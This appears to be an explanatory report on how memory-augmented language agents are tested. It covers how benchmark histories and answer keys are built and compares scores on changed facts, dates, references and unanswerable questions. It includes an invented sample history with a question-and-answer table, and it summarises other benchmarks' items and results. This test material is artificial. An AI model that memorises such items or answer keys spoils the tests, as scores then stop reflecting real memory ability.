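# Testing whether memory-augmented language agents track changed facts, resolve references and refuse unanswerable questions

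## What a memory-augmented agent is and how its memory is questioned

A memory-augmented agent is a program, built around a language model, that keeps records of past conversations or actions and consults them later. The language model takes in text and produces a continuation. The rest of the agent supplies the model's input, runs tools such as a web search or a code editor, and stores information that should be kept after the conversation ends. Examples include personal assistants that keep track of a user's preferences from one week to the next and coding agents that return to the same project over many days.

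Testers usually check such memory by giving the agent a *history*, asking a question that depends on it, and comparing the reply with an answer key. The history is divided into dated sessions and contains everything that users told the agent, and everything the agent did, before the test question. The question may be about a fact that has changed since the user first gave it, a length of time, the person a pronoun such as "she" refers to, or something the user never mentioned.

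### Why the records lie outside the model

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while people use it, so any information about a particular user must be in the text it receives. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory, which rereads the same project description every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

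The simplest remedy is to give the model the whole history each time. But long-term histories can far exceed the context window, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Windows have grown a great deal, but Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), who listed sizes from 128,000 tokens to at least 10 million in *Mem0*, argued that the growth delays the problem without solving it. They also doubted that a big enough window would suffice. A user may mention being vegetarian, spend hours on programming questions and then ask about dinner, which leaves one useful remark among thousands of tokens of code. Du cites research finding that models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material from its beginning or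 end. Long inputs also take a lot of computation, because attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, requires an amount that grows with the square of the length.

Developers can shorten the history by summarising it, but each round of summarising drops rare details, a problem Du calls summarization drift. For example, a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. Du therefore recommends an external store that keeps the full raw records for any agent that runs for more than a handful of sessions.

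These arguments support having some store outside the model, but they do not show how elaborate it should be, and Chhikara and colleagues were describing their own company's product. Some histories also fit in the model's window. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides test histories of two standard lengths, and the shorter, at about 115,000 tokens, fits into a window of 128,000. With a history that short, testers can run a *full-history baseline*, in which the model reads the whole history without searching it.

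### A small history to work with

The following history is an invention, small enough to check by hand.

| Session | What the user reports |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 March 2026 | The user lives in Leeds and commutes 20 minutes by bus. |
| Friday 10 April 2026 | The user's sister, Ana, recommends a dentist, Dr Okoye, and the user goes to see her. |
| Tuesday 2 June 2026 | The user moved to Bristol "on Saturday". |
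| Saturday 20 June 2026 | "I saw her again and she filled the tooth today." |

A realistic history would scatter these sessions among dozens or hundreds of others about recipes, spreadsheets and holiday plans.

### Indexing, retrieval and reading

Wu, Wang and colleagues divide memory into three stages. Indexing turns each session into items in the *store*, which is whatever record of the history the agent keeps outside the model. Retrieval turns the question into a search query and collects the items that best match it. In the reading stage, a language model called the *reader* receives the question and those items and writes the answer.

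The store is a list of key-value pairs (k₁, v₁), (k₂, v₂), .... The value v is the text that the reader will see, and the key k is what the search compares with the question. Many systems use the same text for both, but a key can also include extra text. For example, the value might be the full conversation of 10 April, while the key adds the line "the user's dentist is Dr Okoye" to make the conversation easier to find. Designers also have to choose how much text one value holds. A whole session often mixes several topics, which makes search and reading harder, whereas a single extracted fact leaves out details that may be needed to answer a later question. A round, which is one user message and the assistant's reply, falls between the two in size.

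Retrieval usually uses keyword search, embedding search or both. Keyword search ranks items by the words they share with the question. Its standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the length of the item. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes keyword search as particularly effective for names and for phrases whose exact wording matters. Embedding search ranks items by how close their meaning is to the question's. A separate model converts the question and each item into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, q·v / (|q||v|), where q and v are the embeddings of the question and the item. It reaches 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Embedding search can therefore match a question about commuting with a remark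 about the bus to the office, even though they share no keywords.

Many systems add reranking, in which a slower model reads the question alongside each candidate and reorders the candidates. The *top k* are the k highest-ranked items, which are passed to the reader. The *gold evidence* is the set of passages that contain the information needed for the right answer, and recall at k is the share of those passages that appear in the top k.

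Suppose the user asks, "Who filled my tooth?" Either kind of search should find the session of 20 June, which contains "filled" and "tooth". But that session refers to the dentist only as "she". Her name is in the session of 10 April, which mentions a dentist but no filling, so the reader needs both sessions. The user's own words can also make a poor query. In Du's example, "Why did that crash?", the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, and the sentence most similar to the question is of little use. Dates raise a related problem. For a question about last weekend, Wu, Wang and colleagues first have a language model work out the range of dates, and then search only the items within it.

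Even after a good search, the reader must put the passages in chronological order, give newer statements precedence over older ones, and calculate with dates. A tester can isolate this stage by giving the reader only the gold evidence, which removes search errors from the result.

Other papers divide the process differently. Wu, Lin and colleagues split indexing into extraction, management and storage, while *MEME* (2026), a test of memory for facts that depend on one another, distinguishes encoding, maintenance and retrieval. "Management" and "maintenance" both cover what happens to a record after the system writes it. Du expresses this as an update rule, M(t+1) = U(M(t), x, a, o, r), where the next state of the store depends on its present state, the latest input x, the agent's action a, the resulting feedback o, and any reward signal r. Because each state builds on the one before, one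 bad entry can affect many later answers.

### Three families of design

*MEME* sorts current designs into three families, according to what becomes of the text on its way into the store.

The first keeps the raw text and searches it. RAW-RAG, the system that Bao and colleagues built, is a clear example. It writes out each conversation with its timestamps, cuts the text into windows of 256 tokens that overlap by 32, and computes an embedding for each window. When a question arrives, the system uses cosine similarity to find the 128 closest windows, a reranking model scores each of them against the question, and the best 15 go to the reader. No language model processes the text before that point. This report uses the name *plain retrieval* for this approach. Research papers often call it naive RAG, after retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a collection of texts and passing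 the results to a language model. In the Leeds and Bristol history, plain retrieval keeps both cities, each in the user's own words, and the reader has to work out which is current.

In the other two families, a language model extracts, rewrites, links or deletes records in the store. Software that does this is called a *memory system*. Mem0, as Chhikara and colleagues described it in 2025, belongs to the family that extracts facts. After each exchange, a language model receives the new messages, the ten before them and a running summary of the conversation, and lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system fetches the ten most similar facts in the store, and the model then chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. On 2 June, a system like this might delete "lives in Leeds" and add "lives in Bristol".

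Mem0 no longer works like that. According to its current documentation, extraction now only adds facts. When a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in the store with their place in time, and the search must rank the current one higher. A published score for "Mem0" may therefore refer to either of two quite different designs, so readers should check which version was tested.

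Some members of this family build a graph, in which people, places and things are nodes and the facts that connect them are links. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces this line of work back to HippoRAG, which searches a knowledge graph with a variant of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Zep (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) adds dates to the links. Each link records when a fact became true and when it stopped being true, and separately when the system entered the fact and when it marked it as out of date. Zep uses a message's timestamp to work out the date meant by a phrase such as "two weeks ago". If it does this correctly, the message of Tuesday 2 June produces a link from the user to Bristol that starts on Saturday 30 May, and the link to Leeds ends on the same day. Zep also keeps the original messages. Its search combines embeddings, BM25 and a walk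 along the graph's links, then reranks the results.

The third family gives the model a set of files to edit. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory, /memories, that persists between sessions, and six commands that let Claude models view, create, rename and delete files, insert text and replace text. An automatic instruction tells the model to look through the directory before it does anything else. The model opens files instead of running a search. After the move, the model might replace "Lives in Leeds" with "Lives in Bristol". The earlier city is then lost unless the model also records it, and a separate line that says "Commute: 20 minutes by bus" stays unchanged until the model edits that too.

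The families overlap. Of the twelve methods that Wu, Lin and colleagues classify, eleven archive raw messages in some form, and several of those also extract summaries or graphs. For testing, a method's family matters less than when a language model interprets the text. In plain retrieval, the model does this after the question arrives, whereas a memory system does part of it beforehand, without knowing what will be asked. Any detail the system leaves out is then lost unless the original text is also kept.

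### The form of a test item

Wu, Wang and colleagues define a test item as (S, q, t_q, a). S is the history, a list of dated sessions (t₁, S₁) to (t_N, S_N) in chronological order. The user asks the question q on the date t_q, which is always later than the last session. The answer a is a short phrase or, for open-ended questions, a description of what a good reply contains. The system receives the sessions one at a time and the question only after all of them, so it has to index the history without knowing the question. According to a copy of the documentation at Ecosyste.ms, the data files have fields for the question, answer, question date, session dates and sessions, and an identifier ending in "_abs" marks a question that the system should decline.

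Let the question date for the Leeds and Bristol history be Wednesday 1 July 2026. Five questions then cover five different demands on memory.

| What the question tests | Question | Right answer | Tempting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed fact | Which city do I live in? | Bristol | Leeds |
| A change that follows from another | How long is my commute now? | Unknown since the move | 20 minutes |
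| Time | How many days after my move did I have the tooth filled? | 21 | 18 |
| Reference | Who filled my tooth? | Dr Okoye | Ana |
| A fact never given | What is my brother's name? | The history does not say | Any name |

Leeds is a *superseded value* because it was true earlier in the history but Bristol has since replaced it. The 3 March session may still match the question better than the 2 June session, because its wording is about living somewhere, while the later session's wording is about moving.

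The commute is a harder case because it involves a *dependent change*, one that the user never states but that follows from another change in the history. *MEME* opens with a nearly identical example, in which a move to a new city casts doubt on a stored commute time. In this user's history, nothing describes the new commute, so the agent should say that the current commute is unknown. It may add that the old one took 20 minutes by bus from the home in Leeds.

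To answer the question about days, an agent must distinguish the date of an event from the date of the session that reports it. On Tuesday 2 June, the user wrote about a move "on Saturday", which was 30 May. From 30 May to 20 June is 21 days. An agent that mistakes the session date for the date of the move counts from 2 June and gets 18. The filling doesn't present this problem because the user reported it on the day it happened.

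The tooth example is difficult because the history contains two women, Ana and Dr Okoye. Both appear in the session of 10 April, and "her" on 20 June could grammatically refer to either. The words "saw her again" and the filling point to the dentist.

The last question is *unanswerable* because the history mentions a sister but no brother. A top-k search still returns k items unless the system discards matches below a minimum score, and the closest match will probably be the passage about Ana. The reader then has a relative's name that it could mistake for the one requested. An agent that replied "I don't know" to everything would handle this question correctly and could also be marked correct on the commute question, but on the other three it would commit a *false refusal*, declining to answer although the history contains the answer.

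## Building the history and the answer key

The answer key of a memory test has to match both what was true of the user on the date of the question and what the history reveals about it. Anyone can check this by eye in the Leeds and Bristol history, but not in a history of several hundred sessions. How far to trust the key then depends mainly on the order in which the builders produced the facts, the conversations and the questions.

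### Conversations first, questions afterwards

Builders have the least control when they produce the conversations first and then look through them for questions. LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024) takes its questions and answers from finished histories, which are long machine-generated chats between two named speakers. *AMA* (2026), a paper about a memory system, reports that the current release has ten conversations averaging 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens each. Some papers still refer to 50 conversations. According to a GitHub post by adymaharana, a project collaborator, the release keeps only the longest of those 50, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

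LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, but the usual score covers only 1,540. Of these, 841 need one passage, 282 need several, 321 concern time and 96 also call for general knowledge. The other 446 are adversarial questions built on false assumptions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) leaves them out on the grounds that they fall outside the standard question-answering setting. A score on the 1,540 is therefore weak evidence of whether a system declines to answer when it should.

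This order works even on conversations nobody scripted. *REALTALK* (2025) applied LoCoMo's procedure to real conversations lasting 21 days, for which annotators wrote 728 questions. But no complete list of the facts exists, so an annotator who takes an answer from session 4 can miss a remark in session 19 that changed it. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites an audit that found serious errors in 6.4% of LoCoMo's answers.

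Questions written this way also tend to be shallow. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) counted the earlier sessions that each question depends on and found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions need evidence from at most two. They also counted the updates and deletions that come before a question and found none in LoCoMo. By that count, LoCoMo cannot show whether a system would answer with the old fact or the updated one.

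The number of conversations matters too. LoCoMo has about 154 questions per conversation, so one badly stored conversation can affect a tenth of the score. Its effective sample is therefore smaller than its 1,540 questions.

### Evidence hidden among unrelated chats

For LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues prepared each question and its evidence before assembling the history. They started from 164 user attributes in five categories, such as belongings, life events and lifestyle. For each attribute, a language model wrote paragraphs about an imagined user's life, then proposed questions and answers from a randomly chosen paragraph. Human experts filtered and rewrote all the questions. They also split each answer into evidence statements, the separate facts needed to reach it.

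Next, a language model played both user and assistant to write a session around each evidence statement, with instructions to reveal the fact incidentally. For example, a user who has bought a car asks for help with car insurance instead of announcing the purchase. This makes the test harder for memory systems that extract facts, because they must extract a detail that was not the point of the conversation. Human editors then confirmed that each fact was present, varied its position in the session, and replaced stiffly worded dates with colloquial ones. They also marked where the evidence appeared, which lets testers calculate recall at k.

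Finally, a program inserts the evidence sessions at random points among unrelated chats and gives every session a plausible date. Some of the unrelated chats come from simulated users whose attributes do not conflict with the evidence. The rest come from ShareGPT and UltraChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. The finished test has 500 questions, including 30 that the builders altered to contain a false premise. In the long version, each question comes with a history of 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens. The short version has 115,000 tokens per question. Testers can use the same program to compile a history of any length.

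The builders know exactly where the gold evidence is, but much less about what the filler contains. Suppose they hide the Bristol session among chats borrowed from strangers, and one stranger asks for a plumber near home in Glasgow. The user now seems to live in a third city, and the answer key may be wrong. In September 2025 Wu and colleagues released a cleaned version of LongMemEval because some history sessions interfered with the correctness of answers. Anyone comparing LongMemEval scores should check which version each tester used.

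Borrowed filler may also make the search too easy. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) object that many tests reach their length by joining short sessions from different users. The topic then changes abruptly at each join, so a system can pick out the relevant part without much reasoning. The objection applies at least partly to LongMemEval. A session about car insurance stands out among strangers' chats about chemistry homework, whereas a real user's history might contain a dozen conversations about the same car.

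Because each question has its own history, a system under test also has to process 500 histories of 115,000 tokens each, or 57.5 million tokens in all, compared with about 166,000 for the whole of LoCoMo. This is a small burden for plain retrieval but a large one for a memory system that passes every message through a language model.

LongMemEval-V2, released in May 2026, uses records of agents' work instead of chats. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) describes its small tier, which has 451 questions. All questions in one domain, such as web tasks, share a single history. The median record of one task is 103,886 tokens long, nearly as long as a complete history in the short version of the original test.

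### Facts before text

Builders gain the most control by deciding the facts before generating any conversations. In *Ground Truth First*, a program creates a timeline of a fictional user's life. Each fact has start and end dates, a class ranging from permanent to ephemeral, and a channel (chat or email). A language model then turns each event into a conversation or a message. The program fills in question templates from the timeline, never from the generated text.

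Applied to the Leeds and Bristol history, the timeline would contain two entries for the user's city:

- (city, Leeds, start unknown, 30 May 2026)
- (city, Bristol, 30 May 2026, no end date)

If someone asks for the current city on date t, the right answer is the value v whose interval contains t (start ≤ t < end). The same timeline gives Leeds on 15 May and Bristol on 1 July without anyone rereading the conversations. It also gives Bristol on 1 June, but the user does not mention the move until 2 June, so no agent could know about it yet. A builder therefore has to record when the user reports each change as well as when it happens.

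Memora, a test by Uddin and colleagues, uses a simulator that saves the complete state of the user's facts before and after every session. The test covers ten fictional users over a week, a month and a quarter, with an average of 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions respectively. Because the simulator tracks every change, the test can include questions that draw on many sessions. The average question depends on 5.3 sessions in the weekly version and 28.4 in the quarterly one, compared with 1.9 in LongMemEval.

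*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) also starts from a structured specification. For every type of fact, it can produce both a change that should replace the old value and a disturbance that should leave that value unchanged, so a system gains nothing from always preferring the newest statement. Other plans contain more than dated facts. The plan for *MEME* includes a graph of which facts depend on which, and StateMemBench starts from programs of events.

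This control makes the test less realistic. Spencer acknowledges that generated users are tidier than real ones. The questions can also cover only what the timeline represents. If the timeline has no entry linking the commute to the home address, the program cannot generate the commute question or determine that the right answer is "unknown".

### How the ranking changed over nine weeks

A dated timeline lets a tester question the same user at several points and calculate the right answers for each date. Spencer did this for six fictional users after three, six and nine weeks. At each point, the same reader, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 108 questions three times.

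| What the reader received | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of limited size, kept up to date by a language model | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Extracted records found by embedding search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Facts from a graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| A summary compiled from the graph and event records, plus facts from the graph | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| The full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
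| No history | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

The limited summary scored about five points higher than the graph at week 3 but twelve points lower at week 9. The size limit caused this reversal because the software discarded old facts as new ones came in. The summary's accuracy on questions about the earliest material fell from 96.3% to 72.2%. The full-history baseline answered 160 of 162 such questions correctly, so the length of the history alone did not cause the drop.

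Six users are a small sample. The shift from summary to graph appeared in five of them (p = 0.063), and in all six when a judge from another model family marked the answers again (p = 0.031). The order of the top two systems at week 9 depended on the judge, with the combined system ahead of the full history under the first judge and behind it under the second.

The nine-week history was also short, at between about 2,800 and 5,200 tokens in total, and the limited summary took up about 1,180. The ranking changed as the history outgrew that summary, and with a larger budget it would presumably change later. The full-history score also rose by 6.5 points, which suggests that the later questions were somewhat easier and that this explains part of the graph's improvement. Spencer, who has since released the combined design as a software library, did not test plain retrieval over the raw text.

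### Checking the text and the questions

A timeline guarantees that the answer key is right about the fictional life, but the writing model may still leave a planted fact out of the generated text. The key then contains an answer that is missing from the history. Spencer's software checks for every planted fact and has the model rewrite any text that lacks one. After several failed attempts, it keeps the text and attaches a warning.

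The opposite error is adding a fact that the timeline lacks. A model writing a chatty session about a new flat in Bristol may invent a flatmate, which gives "Do I live alone?" an answer that isn't in the timeline. Spencer's check does not look for additions, and at least one got through to a later stage. Memora checks for both errors. Three language models independently judge whether the session expresses the intended fact and adds no others, and the software regenerates the session unless all three agree that it does. People then inspect 5% of each user's conversations and reject the whole batch if they find any inconsistency.

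Additions are harder to catch in filler, because they may contradict a fact planted hundreds of sessions away. Checking each session on its own will miss such contradictions, so the builder has to keep a full list of planted facts and compare the filler with it.

Builders should also confirm that someone with the whole history can answer each question. Spencer gave a language model all the text for each user, and it answered 215 of 220 generated questions correctly. The only evidence for each of the other five was an email from someone other than the user, such as a relative, and the model declined to state its contents as fact. Spencer removed these questions but noted that the same caution protects an agent from false claims planted in its inbox. Before writing the key, the builder has to decide whether "my aunt says the party is on Friday" counts as knowing the date of the party.

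A question also fails to test memory if the model can answer it from training. If a history mentions a real novelist, for example, the model may know the novelist's birthplace without having stored anything. Using invented people, firms and places prevents this. According to Spencer, leading models answered 70% to 85% of questions correctly on one part of a test called MemGym while the real names were still in place.

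The direct check is to ask every question without the history. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) did this with the short version of LongMemEval, and two Qwen models scored 9.0% each while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 17.6%. These scores overstate how many questions can be answered without the history, because a model should get the 30 unanswerable questions right by replying that it lacks the information. Each Qwen model got 45 of the 500 questions right, so as few as 15 of those answers may have come from guesswork or general knowledge. At least 58 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 88 right answers were to answerable questions. Some of these may have been to questions that ask for a recommendation, where sensible general advice can satisfy the judge.

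A tester should therefore report the no-history score separately for answerable questions and measure it again for each test and each reader. Without a history, the same three models scored 2.3% to 8.5% on another test, MINT-Eval, and 20.9% to 28.5% on a third, PersonaMem-v2.

### Choosing the length

The short version of LongMemEval fits into current context windows, so a system can do well on it by reading the whole history. Spencer cites a study, ConvoMem, in which this approach beat retrieval-based memory for histories of up to about 150 conversations.

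The long version is a much harder test of search. The memory system in *MemStrata* (2026) passes 24,000 tokens to the reader, which is about 22% of a short LongMemEval history and 1.6% of a long one. Both versions use the same questions, so a tester can compare scores to see how much the extra filler lowers them.

Tavakoli and colleagues built BEAM to make longer conversations without joining unrelated chats. It has 2,000 questions about 100 conversations, which range from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each conversation begins with a profile of the user, a network of family and friends, a timeline and 15 to 20 storylines. A language model uses these to write a plan of dated points, and a second model adds points that create contradictions, updated facts and standing instructions. Other steps then generate the user's messages and the assistant's replies. One plan cannot fill 10 million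 tokens, so the longest conversations use ten plans, each written with a summary of the earlier ones and an outline of those to come.

For a BEAM question about an updated fact, a language model picks the original fact and its revision from the plan and retrieves the messages that express them. It then writes a question and an answer and cites its evidence. Human reviewers keep two questions for each of ten abilities, or 20 per conversation. BEAM therefore has more control over its facts than LoCoMo, but less than *Ground Truth First*, because a language model still writes the answers and people have to catch its mistakes.

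| Test | Histories | Length of each history | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 10 | About 16,600 tokens | 1,540, or 1,986 with the adversarial ones |
| LongMemEval, short | 500 | About 115,000 tokens | 500 |
| LongMemEval, long | 500 | About 1.5 million tokens | The same 500 |
| BEAM | 100 | About 100,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 |
| Memora | 10 users at each of three lengths | 155 to 1,991 sessions on average | 600 |
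| *Ground Truth First* | 20 | Up to about 5,200 tokens | 383 |

BEAM's tiers differ greatly, which its total doesn't show. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) used the 100,000-token tier, which has 20 conversations and 400 questions, while the million-token tier has 35 conversations and 700 questions. A published BEAM score means little unless the tier is reported, since the smallest conversations are no harder to fit into a context window than a short LongMemEval history.

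Long tests take a lot of work to build, so developers are tempted to reuse them. *MemStrata* reports results on 300 questions from the million-token tier and notes that earlier experiments had already used the other 400, so no unused questions remain for repeating the test. A test generated from a timeline is easier to replace because a new random seed produces new users, new facts and a new answer key.

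## Testing whether the agent uses the current value of a changed fact

The simplest change to test is one that the history states outright, as when a user reports living in Leeds and later reports moving to Bristol. A person who had read both messages would believe the later one. An agent that relies on search has more trouble, because keyword and embedding search ignore dates, and "I live in Leeds" and "I live in Bristol" match the question "Where do I live?" about equally well. The old value may also appear far more often. After two years in Leeds, a user may have asked about its buses, schools and restaurants in forty sessions but mentioned the move only once. If ten of those sessions rank above the message about the move, a model that receives only the top ten results has no evidence of the move.

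A search can therefore return the old statement, the new one or both. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how stored memories mislead agents, groups its changed-fact cases by which of these the search returns. If it returns both, the model reading them has to choose. A memory system could avoid this by replacing the old record, but an audit found that Mem0 rarely changes existing records.

An agent that always uses the newest statement can also get questions wrong. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes new values that replace old ones from those that correct something that was never true and those that hold in a different context. For example, a user who works in Bristol on weekdays and goes home to Leeds at weekends has two current cities. A test therefore also needs control questions whose right answer is still the earlier value.

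### Counting superseded values separately

A test of changed facts should record whether each answer gives the current value, gives the superseded value or fails in some other way. Suppose two agents each answer 60% of the questions correctly. If one gives the old value in every remaining case, it is finding the right topic but choosing the wrong version. If the other keeps replying that it doesn't know, it has probably failed to keep or retrieve the fact. The two agents have the same accuracy but need different fixes. Their errors also affect users differently, because a user will notice a refusal but may not notice that an agent has sent a parcel to last year's address.

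To count the outcomes, a tester needs an answer key that lists both the old value and the current one. Anyone who builds the test from a dated timeline already has both.

### MemoryAgentBench: a list of numbered facts

The conflict task in MemoryAgentBench reduces the problem to numbered lists of facts. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, built the lists from pairs of statements in MQuAKE, a dataset for research on editing what language models know. Each pair consists of a true fact and a false rewrite of it. The researchers placed the rewrite after the original and told each system that higher numbers mean newer facts. One list first attributes *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais and later to Thomas Kyd, so the right answer is Thomas Kyd.

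There are four lists, which range from 455 statements (about 6,000 tokens) to 18,332 (about 262,000). Each list comes with 100 questions that need one fact and 100 that need a chain of facts. A program marks an answer as right if it contains the expected words. These are published results for the longest list:

| System | One fact | Chain of facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, full history | 78% | 28% |
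| GPT-4o, full history | 60% | 5% |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 54% | 5% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 48% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 45% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 18% | 2% |
| Zep | 7% | 3% |

The search and memory systems used GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Keyword search (BM25) scored far higher than Mem0 and Zep, but the comparison was not quite even. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave Mem0 and Zep the text in pieces of 4,096 tokens, while BM25 searched pieces of 512 tokens.

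Hu and colleagues describe the task as a test of "selective forgetting", but *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) points out that it tests whether a system can retrieve the edit, not whether it can make the original disappear. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program for the task that contains no language model. It recognises 35 sentence patterns, keeps only the highest-numbered statement about each fact, and follows chains from one fact to the next. It answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly. On the longest list it scored 88% and 36%, better than every system in the table.

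Their audit also found that, for 67 of the 158 questions the program missed, the answer key relies on a statement that a later one had overwritten. For example, one question asks for the capital of the country where a certain footballer's sport began. In that list the country is India, and the latest statement gives India's capital as Grosseto, but the key gives New Delhi. A system that follows the stated rule perfectly will be marked wrong. These questions make up 34 of the 100 chain questions for the longest list. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the full list, was marked correct on 84.7% of the questions the program solved but only 10.4% of the 67.

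Other questions involve no change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 115 of the 376 one-fact questions their program solved depended on a fact stated only once. A model may know some of these facts from training. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the one-fact questions for the shortest list without showing it the list. The model answered 19 of the 26 questions about unchanged facts correctly and none of the 74 about changed facts. A tester who uses this task should therefore report results for the changed facts separately and leave out the 67 disputed items.

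### Showing the latest fact with and without the old one

A wrong answer on the conflict task may mean that the search missed the new statement or that the reader received it but did not use it. Poikarayil and colleagues designed an experiment to test the reader alone. For each of the 74 changed facts in the shortest list, they gave the reader four statements. In one condition, it received the latest statement about the fact and three unrelated ones. The other condition differed only in that the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. The prompt told the reader to rely only on the supplied statements, even when they contradicted ordinary world knowledge, to treat higher numbers as newer, and to return the shortest possible answer.

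| Reader | Latest fact, three unrelated | Latest fact, old fact, two unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

Across the two models, 50 answers changed from right to wrong, and in all 50 the model gave the old value. The latest fact was in the model's input each time, so better search would not have helped. The larger and newer model was much less affected. Both models are small and from the same family, and leading models may well do better still.

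These results come from the main prompt, which the researchers fixed before the final runs. An earlier, exploratory prompt encouraged the model to reply "UNKNOWN" when unsure, and it produced very different numbers with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Statements supplied | Latest value | Old value | "UNKNOWN" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest fact only | 28 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Latest fact, three unrelated | 39 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
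| Latest fact, old fact, two unrelated | 9 | 27 | 38 | 0 |

The old statement also hurt performance under this prompt, but the refusals make its effect hard to measure. Even when the model read only the latest fact, it made 46 false refusals on 74 questions. Changing the prompt's wording raised accuracy without the old fact from 52.7% to 100%, so results from the two prompts should never be pooled. The 100% figures are less impressive because the researchers developed the main prompt on the same 74 questions, but that does not explain the gap between two conditions that shared the prompt.

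The choice of facts is a bigger limitation. The old values in this task are mostly true in the real world and the new ones are false, so a model that answers "Paris" instead of "Harare" for the capital of France may be answering from its training. Training alone cannot explain the result, because the same model scored 74 out of 74 when the old statements were absent. But an old statement may cause more errors when it agrees with what the model already knows. Nothing in a model's training favours Leeds over Bristol as a particular user's home, so the effect could be weaker for personal facts. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest testing this by using unfamiliar names or reversing the order of the two values.

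They also varied how much text the keyword search returned. On the shortest list, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of all 100 questions correctly with about four statements and 32% with about 34, although the newest statement was present every time. On the changed facts alone, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%. The old statement was also present at both sizes, so the additional unrelated statements must have made a difficult choice harder. The model answered 14 questions correctly only with the smaller amount of text. When it received more, it answered four of them with "UNKNOWN" and ten with some other value. On the next list, of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. Retrieving more text to improve recall can therefore lower the final score.

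### Listing the versions before choosing

If models have trouble choosing between values while they answer, splitting the work into two steps may help. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, compared two ways of using the same ten search results from the conflict task. In the first, GPT-4o-mini answered directly. In the second, it listed every statement that matched the question, with its number, and a short program picked the one with the highest number. Average accuracy on one-fact questions rose from 67.2% to 78.0%, and on the longest list from 61% to 82%.

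When a language model, rather than the program, picked from the list, the average was 76.0%, and the two methods tied on the longest list. GPT-4o-mini could therefore compare the numbers well enough once it had a clean list. The two-step method also used a different prompt, output format and temperature (a setting for how much a model's output varies), so the listing step may not account for all of the improvement.

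The two-step method showed no benefit on conversations. On 45 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, with session dates in place of serial numbers, it got 26 right and the direct method got 29, a difference well within chance. Statements in the conflict task follow fixed templates, whereas LongMemEval users mention facts in passing, which probably makes them easier for the listing step to miss.

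Another option is to remove superseded facts before they reach the reader model. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that this helped a lot on one-fact questions but initially made results worse on chains of facts. The fact-extraction prompt had been tuned on the same questions, so even the positive result needs to be repeated on new ones. Asking the agent to reconsider does not work as a substitute. In *MemSyco-Bench*, following up with "Are you sure?" lowered average performance by 26.9% when the model had the full conversation and by 18.6% when it used Mem0.

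### StateMemBench: traps set in conversations

StateMemBench tests whether an agent uses the current value of a fact that has changed during a dialogue, and records which wrong answer the agent gives. Fan, Liu and colleagues released it in August 2026 with the paper *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*. Its 234 scenarios cover research projects, shopping and personal finance. Of these, 190 are short, with 18 sessions, about 3,000 tokens and one question each. The other 44 interleave three storylines over about 38 sessions and 7,000 to 15,000 tokens, and each has a three-part question. Counting each part separately, there are 322 questions.

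Each scenario starts as a program of events, such as "set a rule", "update a value" or "cancel an exception", and replaying it gives the right answer. The builders also wrote simple programs that imitate careless readers. One returns the most recently mentioned value, another returns the value mentioned most often, and another repeats a stated total without recalculating it. A scenario becomes a trap when one of these simple programs gives a different answer from the full replay. A language model turns the events into dialogue only after that.

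The scenarios cover five failure modes:

| Mode | Questions | How a careless reader goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 116 | It sticks to an earlier, emphatic commitment after the situation has changed |
| Sequence | 72 | It repeats a calculated value after one of the inputs has changed |
| Salience | 51 | It prefers a frequently mentioned option to the correct one, which came up quietly |
| Compound | 44 | It meets several of these problems at once |
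| Anti-trap | 39 | It discards an earlier answer that is still right |

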